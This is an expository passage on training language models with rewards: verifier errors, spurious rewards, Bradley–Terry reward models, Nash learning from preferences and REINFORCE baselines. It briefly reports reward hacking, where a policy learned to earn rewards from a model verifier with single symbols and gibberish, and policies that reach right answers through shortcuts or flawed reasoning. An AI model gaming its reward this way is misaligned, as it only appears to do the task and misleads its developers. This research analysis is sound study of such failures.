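*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) measured both kinds of error in mathematics. GPT-4o labeled 8,000 answers to problems from four training sets as right or wrong, and the researchers confirmed that its labels closely matched people's. When three common rule-based checkers accepted an answer, it was correct more than 99% of the time. But on average they accepted only 86% of the correct answers, and on one difficult dataset only 78%. On general science questions, they accepted less than 60%. The checkers also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems with more complicated answers.

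Models used as verifiers tend to err the other way. Gupta and Joshi collect error rates from several studies, and subtracting the rates gives the factor *a* − *b* for each verifier:

| Verifier | Correct answers accepted (*a*) | Wrong answers accepted (*b*) | *a* − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 89.6% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language model as verifier, MATH-500 | 83.8% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
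| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, on answers with artificial errors | 60.8% | 2.0% | 0.59 |

The errors are not random, so the last column does not predict the speed of learning. One verifier without access to a reference answer caught 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% as the model writing them became stronger. The same verifier rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. An error rate measured before training may therefore be badly out of date by the end.

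Huang and colleagues combined the two kinds of verifier, using a model only to re-examine answers that the rules had rejected. Qwen2.5-7B trained with this combination averaged 57.3% over six benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when trained with rules alone. Fine-tuning the model verifier on labelled verdicts made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but the policy trained with it averaged only 55.6%. After about 450 steps, that policy had learned to earn rewards with single symbols and gibberish. A verifier that outputs its verdict without first writing out reasoning did not have this problem.

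Aggarwal and colleagues found that the choice of verifier matters most when answers are hard to compare. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter model, which started with an average score of 13.3%, on two datasets with three verifiers:

| Verifier | Mostly numerical answers | Equations, matrices and similar |
|---|---|---|
| math-verify (rules) | 28.7% | 16.3% |
| general-verifier (1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned for checking) | 29.9% | 9.5% |
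| GPT-OSS-120B (general-purpose model) | 30.5% | 31.8% |

The small verifier matched human judgments in 83% of the 168 disputed cases, yet training with it on the harder dataset left the policy worse than before. The large verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, may have done better partly because it had also generated that dataset's reference answers, by majority vote over eight attempts, and so was comparing the policy's answers with its own.

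### Errors in the reference

Even a perfect comparison gives the wrong reward if the reference is wrong. If the answer key in the worked example says Sydney, exact match rewards A and penalizes B, and each training step makes the policy less accurate.

Reference answers can be wrong even when leading experts write them. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists. They asked for numerical values instead of formulas wherever possible, to avoid the errors of a model judge. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have failed several problems, but consulting the contributors revealed subtle errors in the original solutions. After the contributors corrected these, the model's answer was right in every such case, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

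*TheoPhysEval* is a test set, but the same comparison made during training would have penalised correct physics. As models improve, wrong references account for a larger share of their apparent failures. If 5% of references are wrong and the policy errs on 2% of problems, about seven in ten of its apparent failures are due to wrong references. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found flaws in all six physics benchmarks it audited, and attributed 63% of the audited error cases to the benchmarks.

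*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes wrong references from faulty comparisons and argues that engineers can often fix the comparisons. In one experiment, researchers replaced all the references with the model's own wrong answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, this lowered the final score on MATH-500 by 9.0 points compared with correct references, although 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers turned out to be right. The drop is smaller than one might expect from a mostly wrong answer key.

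### Spurious rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, took this further. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the correct reward with worse and worse substitutes. The model initially solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500. After 300 steps, its score had risen as follows:

| An answer earns 1 if | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| It matches the correct answer | 29.1 |
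| It matches the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| It matches a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| It puts something in the required answer box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models trained in the same way mostly gained nothing from the random and incorrect rewards, and sometimes got worse. Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to the Qwen model's existing tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning. It did so in 65% of its answers before training, though it couldn't run the code, and these answers were more often correct. Training with spurious rewards raised the share to 90% or more. Making the model begin every answer with a sentence about using Python raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, which is good evidence that this tendency caused part of the gain from spurious rewards.

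Random rewards can strengthen a habit even though they are as likely to favour one answer as another, which makes the average advantage zero. GRPO *clips* its updates, ignoring the gradient from a token once its probability has moved too far. Shao and colleagues show that clipping treats likely and unlikely tokens differently and tends to reinforce what the model already does often. When they removed clipping, the steady improvement disappeared, and performance in individual runs rose or fell by chance.

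One objection is that the starting score may have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers, including this one, with official or standardised results for the same models. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were much too low, often because of a poor prompt or a parser that missed correct answers. Some of the trained models scored worse than the original models did when tested properly. When the starting score is this low, training can produce a large gain merely by teaching the model the test's format.

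Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer benchmark, the Qwen model reproduced none. They then trained it on randomly generated arithmetic that it couldn't have memorised. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards made training unstable without reliable gains, and reversed rewards quickly damaged the model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorisation account with an analysis of the model's internal layers. But memorisation may not be the whole explanation, since long arithmetic expressions are a different task from competition problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studied random rewards with training data that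 its researchers believe the model had not seen, and concluded that the clipped updates mainly change how varied the model's answers are.

On problems from AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the substitutes changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The experiments therefore don't show that correct rewards are unnecessary. A higher benchmark score after training is common evidence that a reward carried useful information, but these experiments show that it isn't proof, especially if the researchers tested a single family of models. The 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* itself says that such gains need not be real improvements in capability.

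### Correct answers and correct reasoning

A reward for the final answer doesn't depend on how the policy reached it. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove that such a reward can nevertheless favour sound reasoning. Let *c* be the probability that the policy's reasoning is sound, α the probability of a correct answer after sound reasoning, and β the probability after flawed reasoning. The average reward is μ = *c*α + (1 − *c*)β. GRPO subtracts this average and divides by the standard deviation σ, so for a large group of answers the expected advantages are

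$$\text{sound: }\frac{(1-c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},\qquad \text{flawed: }\frac{-c\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

If α is greater than β, the first advantage is positive and the second is negative. With *c* = 0.4, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, they are +0.72 and −0.48, so sound reasoning becomes more common.

This is the earlier result about random errors in another form, and it has the same weaknesses. A check on the final answer is a noisy check on the reasoning, accepting sound reasoning with probability α and flawed reasoning with probability β. The theorem concerns averages, and an individual answer that is right by luck earns the same reward as one that is right for good reasons. In the example above, both have an advantage of +0.92. The theorem also depends heavily on the assumption that α exceeds β. As Wen and colleagues acknowledge, this assumption can fail when a bias from pretraining happens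 to produce the right answer, and training then reinforces the bias.

They compared a model with 32 billion parameters before and after training on competition mathematics, and counted an answer only if both the result and the reasoning were correct. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the trained model stayed ahead even when each model had 1,024 attempts per problem. When they counted only final answers, the original model caught up, often by reaching the right number through flawed reasoning. The difference was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and there was no improvement on a third, which contains many physics problems. A model with 8 billion parameters judged the reasoning and people checked only some of its verdicts, so its errors affect these results. After 180 training steps, the policy answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of the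 correct answers still rested on faulty reasoning.

Other experiments found less benefit. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, trained models on two problems that each have exactly one best solution, scheduling activities and finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. Scores rose, but often because the models had learned superficial shortcuts. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that two measures of reasoning quality can fall during training. On the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, however, both measures rose, one from 0.23 to 0.51 and the other from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. The paper suggests that reasoning improves when the policy can't succeed without it. On easier problems, a policy can reach the right answer by a shortcut, which the reward doesn't discourage.

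## Learning a score from pairwise preferences

Where no program can check an answer, developers rely on people's preferences between pairs of answers. But policy-gradient training requires a number for every answer the policy samples, and nobody has compared those new answers with anything. Developers therefore fit a reward model to existing comparisons and use it to score the new answers.

### The Bradley–Terry model

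The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a positive strength, and the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another is its share of their combined strength. If we write each strength as the exponential of a reward *r*, the probability depends only on the difference between the rewards:

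$$P(B\succ A)=\frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B}+e^{r_A}}=\sigma(r_B-r_A),\qquad \sigma(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

Suppose that a reward model gives the correct answer B ("Canberra") 1.2 and the false answer A ("Sydney") 0.4. Their strengths are 3.32 and 1.49, so the predicted probability that an annotator prefers B is 3.32/4.81, or 0.69. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the annotator's actual choice. With *w* for the preferred answer and *l* for the rejected one, it is

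$$L=-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

The loss is 0.371 if the annotator chose B and 1.171 if the annotator chose A. This is logistic regression in which the input is the difference between the two rewards and the label is the annotator's choice. The derivative of the loss is −(1 − σ) with respect to the preferred answer's reward and +(1 − σ) with respect to the other's. After a vote for B, the step therefore raises B's reward and lowers A's, each with weight 0.31, the probability the model had assigned to a vote for A. After a vote for A, the weights would be 0.69 and the directions would be reversed.

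If 69% of annotators choose B, these pushes cancel and the gap stays at 0.8. If all choose B, no finite gap minimises the loss, and further training keeps widening the gap. According to Lambert, developers usually make only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

Comparisons determine only differences between rewards. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the prediction at 0.69. Since annotators compare answers to the same prompt, the model could add a different constant for each prompt without changing its loss. A reward of 1.2 therefore doesn't mean that an answer is good, and scores for different prompts aren't directly comparable. These constants don't affect training that maximises the average reward, because the policy's probabilities for each prompt always sum to 1, so the constants contribute nothing to the gradient.

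The formula also assumes that one reward per answer can account for annotators' preferences. If the refusal C has a reward of 0, the model predicts that 60% of annotators prefer A to C, and it must then predict that 77% prefer B to C. Three answers allow three comparisons, but their rewards have only two independent differences, so real preferences may not fit any set of rewards.

Most reward models are language models with a different output. In place of a probability for every token in the vocabulary, a small linear layer computes a single number from the network's internal representation of the text, a long vector *h*:

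$$r(x,y)=w^{\top}h(x,y)+b$$

The network reads the prompt and one answer, and the training program takes the score at the last token, the only position whose representation can depend on the whole answer. The program discards the outputs at all earlier tokens, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) explains. During training, the network scores both answers of a pair separately, and the constant *b* cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. After training, the network can score a single answer without a second one for comparison.

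### Prediction error and distance

The weight of 0.31 tells us how wrong the prediction was, but the size of the update also depends on how easily the parameters can move the two rewards apart:

$$\|\nabla L\|=\big(1-\sigma(r_w-r_l)\big)\,\big\|\nabla(r_w-r_l)\big\|$$

For the linear layer's weights, the second factor equals the distance between the two representations, ‖*h_w* − *h_l*‖. For the rest of the network, *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound proportional to the same distance, assuming that the representations change smoothly with the parameters.

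If two pairs have the same reward gap of 0.8 but distances of 10 and 1 between their representations, their gradients on the linear layer have sizes of 3.1 and 0.31. Even if the model ranked the closer pair the wrong way round, with a gap of −0.8, that pair's gradient would be only 0.69. In the worked example, A and B differ by a single word, so their representations are probably closer to each other than to that of "I don't know". Comparing A with B, which teaches the model to prefer a true answer to a false one, would then produce a weaker update than comparing either with "I don't know".

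Xie and colleagues confirmed the effect by grouping pairs with nearly equal prediction errors. Within each group, the gradient still grew with distance. On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and gradients. Many of these pairs consist of a working program and a copy with one mistake.

Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the average distance divided by the pair's own distance. If the average is 5, the distant pair above gets a weight of 0.5 and the close pair a weight of 5, and both gradients on the linear layer become 1.55. NormBT uses a running average because the scale of the representations changes during training. The optimiser treats the weight as a constant.

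The experiments used two small base models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and two sets of 80,000 preference pairs. The table shows RewardBench accuracy in percent, for reasoning and for the average of all four categories:

| Base model and training pairs | Reasoning, standard loss | Reasoning, NormBT | Average, standard loss | Average, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Unified-Feedback | 75.4 | 80.7 | 72.3 | 73.6 |
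| Llama, Unified-Feedback | 71.7 | 76.9 | 75.2 | 77.0 |
| Gemma, Skywork | 77.5 | 80.7 | 78.6 | 80.1 |
| Llama, Skywork | 67.1 | 74.6 | 80.3 | 81.5 |

In a repeat with five random seeds and 40,000 pairs, reasoning improved by 5.2 ± 2.1 points. NormBT does worse on pairs whose answers are far apart. Llama trained on the Skywork pairs lost 2.2 points on chat and 1.1 on safety. The method also assumes that closely matched pairs are informative. If two answers are near-duplicates and the annotator picked one at random, NormBT amplifies the noise. Xie and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using curated data and removing pairs with equal ratings. They also had the reward models pick the best of up to 402 sampled answers, and a larger reward model rated NormBT's choices higher. They did not train a policy with reinforcement learning.

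### Margins, smoothing, ties and rankings

If annotators also rate the answers, developers can take the strength of a preference into account by subtracting a *margin* *m*, such as the difference between the ratings, inside the loss:

$$L=-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l-m)$$

When the reward gap is 0.8, adding a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.371 to 0.798 and the gradient weight from 0.31 to 0.55, so training pushes the rewards further apart. Lambert reports that Meta used margins for Llama 2 but dropped them for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale. Another version multiplies the loss by the margin, but neither version consistently beat the standard loss in Xie and colleagues' experiments. Ratings can also be noisy, and a margin passes their errors on to the reward model.

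*Label smoothing* deals with mistaken labels, and with gaps that grow without limit when all labels agree. It treats each label as wrong with a small probability ε:

$$L=-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(r_l-r_w)$$

If ε is 0.1, the gradient weight for the example falls from 0.31 to 0.21, and it reaches zero at a gap of 2.2, where the predicted preference is 90%. Smoothing weakens every update, including those that were already too weak. It lowered the average RewardBench accuracy of both models that Xie and colleagues tested it on, by 2.3 and 0.9 points.

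Smoothing also assumes that mistakes are random. If annotators tend to choose the longer answer, their errors favor length, and subtracting the same ε from every weight doesn't remove that bias. Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025), in *One Goal, Many Challenges*, tested smoothing on DPO, which applies a similar loss directly to the policy. In 30% of their training pairs, the preferred answer was much longer than the other. Smoothing shortened the policy's answers from 407 to 366 tokens on average, but GPT-4 chose them over a supervised model's answers in 34% of cases, compared with 36% without smoothing. With 150 test prompts, that difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that smoothing raised the win rate.

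Annotators sometimes find two answers equally good, an outcome for which the Bradley–Terry model has no probability. In 1967 Rao and Kupper extended the model with a parameter θ that makes a win harder:

$$P(B\succ A)=\frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B}+\theta e^{r_A}}$$

With θ = 2, the probabilities for the example are 0.53 for B, 0.18 for A and 0.29 for a tie. Developers can then train on ties instead of discarding them or forcing a choice. In *Reward Lightning*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) considered a loss of this kind for a model that scores videos, but found that it still widened the reward gap on easy pairs, such as a real video against a generated one. The model learned to separate these by superficial artefacts, and became worse at judging pairs of similar quality. They therefore capped the reward gap of easy pairs at the running average for hard pairs, so an easy pair has no gradient once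 its gap exceeds the cap. Unlike NormBT, which gives less weight to dissimilar pairs, the cap removes only those that the model already separates well.

If annotators rank several answers, the Plackett–Luce model treats the ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the answers, then the best of the rest. For the ranking B, A, C and rewards of 1.2, 0.4 and 0, the probability is

$$\frac{3.32}{3.32+1.49+1}\times\frac{1.49}{1.49+1}=0.57\times0.60=0.34$$

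The Plackett–Luce model gives the probability of a whole ranking, and with two answers it is the Bradley–Terry model. Instead of modeling whole rankings, InstructGPT's developers split each ranking into all its pairs. They kept the pairs from one prompt in the same batch, because treating them as unrelated examples can make the reward model overfit to that prompt.

### Judges that write reasons

None of these losses records why an annotator preferred an answer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) identifies this as a basic weakness. An annotator may choose B over A because B is true, polite or neatly formatted, and the reward model can only infer the reason from patterns across many pairs. The model also produces its score without writing out its reasoning, so it may rely on surface features when a judgement needs several steps.

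A *generative reward model*, or judge, is a language model that receives the prompt and both answers, writes an assessment and then gives a verdict. For example, it could note that Canberra is the capital before comparing the style of A and B. Developers can prompt an existing model to do this, or train one by rewarding verdicts that match annotators' labels. Training a judge this way turns a preference into a verifiable reward, but lucky guesses are a bigger problem than in mathematics because a judge that guesses between two answers will be right half the time.

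Judges need more computation than ordinary reward models because they generate text, and a judge that only compares pairs can't score a single answer. The order of the two answers can also affect the verdict. Lambert wrote in February 2026 that judges tended to do worse than ordinary reward models on reward model benchmarks, even though many developers already used judges to create preference data.

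### Length and style

The best-known surface bias is a preference for longer answers. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites a finding that annotators or AI labellers chose the longer answer in 56–63% of pairs across several open datasets. Some of these choices may be sensible, since longer answers can contain more information. But if a reward model can detect only length, and the longer answer wins 60% of the time, the fitted score gap is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, in favour of the longer answer in every pair. A policy that maximises this reward will always choose the longer answer, even though labellers preferred it only 60% of the time.

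RM-Bench measures this kind of bias by rewriting correct and incorrect answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The correct answer has a more elaborate style than the incorrect one on the Easy split, the same style on Normal, and a less elaborate style on Hard. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B on the Skywork pairs. It chose the correct answer 87.6% of the time on Easy but 42.4% on Hard, below the 50% expected from random guessing. NormBT doesn't solve this problem, since it raised accuracy on Hard only from 29.5% to 32.5% in Xie and colleagues' test with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma.

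To reduce the bias, Wang and colleagues changed the weights of the existing pairs instead of collecting new ones. They first sampled many slightly altered copies of the trained reward model. If the copies that fit a particular training pair better also do better on the Hard split, giving that pair more weight should improve accuracy there. From these correlations they calculated the weights that should raise accuracy on Hard and lower it on Easy, and then trained the reward model again. Averaged over five runs, the changes in percentage points were:

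| Target for the weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three difficulty splits | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| Splits separated by subject | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 | +1.7 | −4.3 |

The first set of weights reduced the model's reliance on style but didn't improve its judgement overall, because losses on Easy offset the gains on Hard. The researchers also used RM-Bench to choose the weights, so RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, is the better test, and both versions did slightly worse on it. An advantage of the method is that a person can inspect the weights. After accuracy collapsed on harmless requests that sound dangerous, Wang and colleagues traced most of the damage to a small class of training pairs. Weights calculated for the 9-billion-parameter model also worked for Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters.

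### Raters who disagree

Removing stylistic biases doesn't help when annotators really want different things. Suppose that 60% of raters rank A over B over C, perhaps because they think Sydney is the capital, and 40% rank B over C over A. If they compare every pair equally often, each row shows how often an answer wins:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
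| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

Most raters prefer A to B, and most prefer A to C, but minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss gives B the highest reward. The best-fitting rewards are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. These rewards imply that 58% of raters prefer B to A, although only 40% do.

We can see why by setting the derivative of the loss with respect to each reward to zero. With equally frequent comparisons, this gives

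$$\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(r_i-r_j)=\sum_{j\neq i}P(i\succ j)$$

The fit can mispredict individual comparisons, but each answer's predicted average win rate must equal its observed average win rate. An answer with a higher reward has a higher predicted average, so the rewards rank the answers by average win rate.

This ranking is the *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it. With 100 raters, A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove the result for any *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects the labels but that the reward model doesn't receive as input, such as a rater's identity, mood or instructions. The proof assumes unlimited data, a score that can take any value for each answer, and randomly chosen pairs. The last assumption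 matters here because B's lead depends on the comparisons with C. If the developers had collected only comparisons of A and B, A would have come first.

Everyone ranks B first or second, and 40% of raters rank A last, so it isn't obvious that A should win. The answer depends on how strongly people feel. If the majority values A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, and the minority values B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0, the average value is 0.60 for A and 0.94 for B. If the majority instead values B at only 0.1, and the minority values B at 1, C at 0.9 and A at 0.8, the averages are 0.92 for A and 0.46 for B. The rankings are the same in both cases, so the comparisons are too. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the average values from such data. In their example of a college admissions chatbot, most users are well off and slightly prefer not to read about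 grants for low-income students. The Borda count therefore favours leaving this information out, even though a minority needs it badly.

The rule also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who favour A pretend to rank C above B, B's average win rate falls to 0.4 and C's rises to 0.5. A's stays at 0.6, so A comes first.

Different instructions to annotators can conflict in the same way. In a public dataset from Anthropic, some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on this data and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of the prompts, compared with 4% for the model trained on the harmlessness labels and 25% for the model trained on both. They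 then trained a model that outputs a distribution of scores for each answer, which is wide where the labels conflict. Ranking answers by the bottom 1% of their distributions cut the rate to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also treats the reward as a distribution and derives the Bradley–Terry model as a special case.

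### Similar answers

An extra answer can also distort the scores when annotators pick a favourite from several answers. The Plackett–Luce model assumes *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which means that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two answers doesn't change when a third is added. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) show in *RLHF and IIA* how this assumption fails when answers resemble each other. Suppose that 60% of people like one kind of answer and 40% like another, and that the list contains two answers of the first kind and one of the second. The majority splits its votes evenly, so the shares are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The minority's answer then gets the highest fitted reward, by log(4/3), or about 0.29, even though it would lose a comparison with either of the other answers alone.

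They tested this with a single question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. Simulated annotators chose GPT-4's fuller answers over GPT-3.5's short ones about 70% of the time. After training on pairs, the reward model predicted their choices with about 70% accuracy. When each list contained one GPT-3.5 answer and three from GPT-4, accuracy fell below 50%. The three GPT-4 answers split 70% of the votes, getting about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer got 30%. The models are old, but better models don't remove the problem, because it comes from splitting the votes among several answers.

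Pairwise labels avoid this vote-splitting, but near-copies can still change the Borda order. Suppose the example includes four wordings of A, which raters consider equally good. Each wording now wins 54% of its comparisons on average and B wins 52%, so A comes first even though no rater has changed their mind. Which answer scores highest therefore depends partly on which answers developers choose to compare.

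### Optimising win rates in a game

*Nash learning from human feedback*, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the single score with a *preference model* that takes both answers as input and outputs the probability that a random annotator prefers the first. This model can represent the whole table of win rates above. Restricting it to a difference between two separate scores gives the Bradley–Terry model again, as *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) points out.

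Training then becomes a game between two policies. Each player wants its answers to win as often as possible, and each pays a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi\succ\pi')-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi'\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can do better by changing only its own. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the penalties guarantee that there is only one. Without them, both players in the example always give A at equilibrium, since A wins a majority against every alternative. Nash learning therefore follows the majority here, unlike the Borda count. The majority is wrong about the capital of Australia, so the learned policy always says Sydney.

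The game's advantage is clearer when preferences form a cycle. If a third of raters rank A over B over C, a third B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, each answer beats the next by two to one. Bradley–Terry gives all three the same reward, so a policy that always answers A looks as good as any other, even though two thirds of raters prefer C to A. The equilibrium without penalties gives each answer a third of the time, and no policy can beat it more than half the time. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that a mixture of answers is unavoidable when no single answer has majority support against the rest.

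Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, describe a simple algorithm by Swamy and colleagues for finding such an equilibrium. An answer's reward is its win rate against answers from the current policy, and each step multiplies the answer's probability by an exponential of that reward:

$$r_t(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_t}\big[P(y\succ y')\big],\qquad \pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)\,e^{r_t(y)/\eta}$$

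The constant η sets the size of the step. With the 60/40 split of raters and the original policy's probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for A, B and C, the rewards are 0.55, 0.55 and 0.30. The step makes C rarer, which lowers B's reward because much of B's win rate comes from beating C. Once C has disappeared, A's reward is higher than B's for any mix of the two. Unlike the Borda count, which averages over a fixed set of opponents, this reward averages over opponents that change with the policy.

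*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites a test in which Munos and colleagues' method won 59.8% of comparisons on summaries against the same model trained with an ordinary reward model. Rosset and colleagues raised a 7-billion-parameter model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 7% to 33%, but they used GPT-4 both as the judge and as a source of better answers, so stronger data may account for part of the gain. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the game to several opponents and reports improvements over other preference methods on instruction following and reasoning. Apart from the reasoning tests, most of this evidence consists of win rates, which these methods maximise, so it is a weaker guide to whether the answers are more accurate.

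## Turning scores into gradients

The average reward depends on the parameters θ only through the probabilities of the answers, so its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi(y\mid x)$$

There are far too many answers to compute this sum. But the derivative of a logarithm is ∇log π = ∇π/π, which rearranges to ∇π = π∇log π. Substituting this, which Lambert calls the log-derivative trick, turns the sum into an average over the policy's own answers:

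$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

One can estimate this average by sampling some answers, scoring them and averaging *r*∇log π.

In the worked example, B scores 1 and the other answers score 0, so only B contributes to the average. The average is B's probability, 0.3, times the gradient of log π(B), (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2), which is the cross-entropy step towards B. The result, (−0.15, 0.21, −0.06), is the gradient of the pass rate.

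### Noise and baselines

Ronald Williams published this estimator in 1992 as REINFORCE, which supposedly stands for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". Lambert suspects that Williams chose the name first and then found words to fit it. In modern terms, the three factors are the learning rate, the reward minus a baseline, and ∇log π.

A single sample gives a poor estimate of the gradient. In the example, the estimate is (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2) with probability 0.3 and zero otherwise, and neither value is close to the true gradient. The variance, meaning the average squared distance from the true gradient, is 0.164. The typical error is the square root of this, 0.40, which is larger than the true gradient's length of 0.26. Averaging 100 samples would reduce the error to 0.04, but each sample requires computation.

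A cheaper remedy is to subtract a *baseline* *b* from every reward. The baseline may depend on the prompt but not on the sampled answer, and it leaves the expected gradient unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=b\sum_y\nabla\pi(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla 1=0$$

The probabilities always sum to 1, so pushing every answer up equally has no effect on average. With *b* = 0.3, the weight is 0.7 when the policy samples B and −0.3 when it samples A or C. The average is still (−0.15, 0.21, −0.06), but the variance falls by more than half, to 0.079. The best constant here, 0.38, lowers the variance only slightly further, to 0.075.

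Baselines matter even more with reward models, whose scores can include an arbitrary constant for each prompt. Adding 10 to all three rewards would not change the expected gradient, but it would raise the variance of the plain estimator to 66.8, about 400 times what it was. Raising the baseline by 10 as well cancels the constant.

A baseline usually estimates the *value*, the average reward the policy earns on the prompt. The advantage is the reward minus this baseline. A running average of all past rewards is easy to compute but ignores how hard the prompt is. If that average is 0.5 and the policy solves a prompt 90% of the time, each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.5, but it would get 0.1 with the prompt's own average as the baseline.

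### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Developers can estimate the value by sampling several answers to one prompt. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) to language models. For each answer, its baseline is the average reward of the others. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

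$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}}=r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_j,\qquad A_i^{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Suppose one of four sampled answers is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The group's mean is 0.25 and its standard deviation is 0.433.

| Method | Correct answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 1 | −1/3 |
| Subtracting the group mean | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 |

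In each row, the correct answer has three times the weight of a wrong one, with the opposite sign. For this group, the three methods give gradients that point in the same direction and differ only in size. Subtracting the whole group's mean breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the answer it applies to. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026) explain in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* that this does little harm, because it only multiplies the expected gradient by (*G* − 1)/*G*, here 3/4. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect because the divisor differs between prompts, which changes how much each prompt counts.

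If the four answers are B, A, A and C, the RLOO estimate is (−0.167, 0.250, −0.083), which is close to the true gradient. The advantages sum to zero, so the change in each answer's logit depends only on the advantages of the samples with that answer. If the wrong answers had all been A, the logit of C would not have changed.

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that the leave-one-out gradient is an average over all pairs of answers in the group, a form that statisticians call a U-statistic. Each pair contributes

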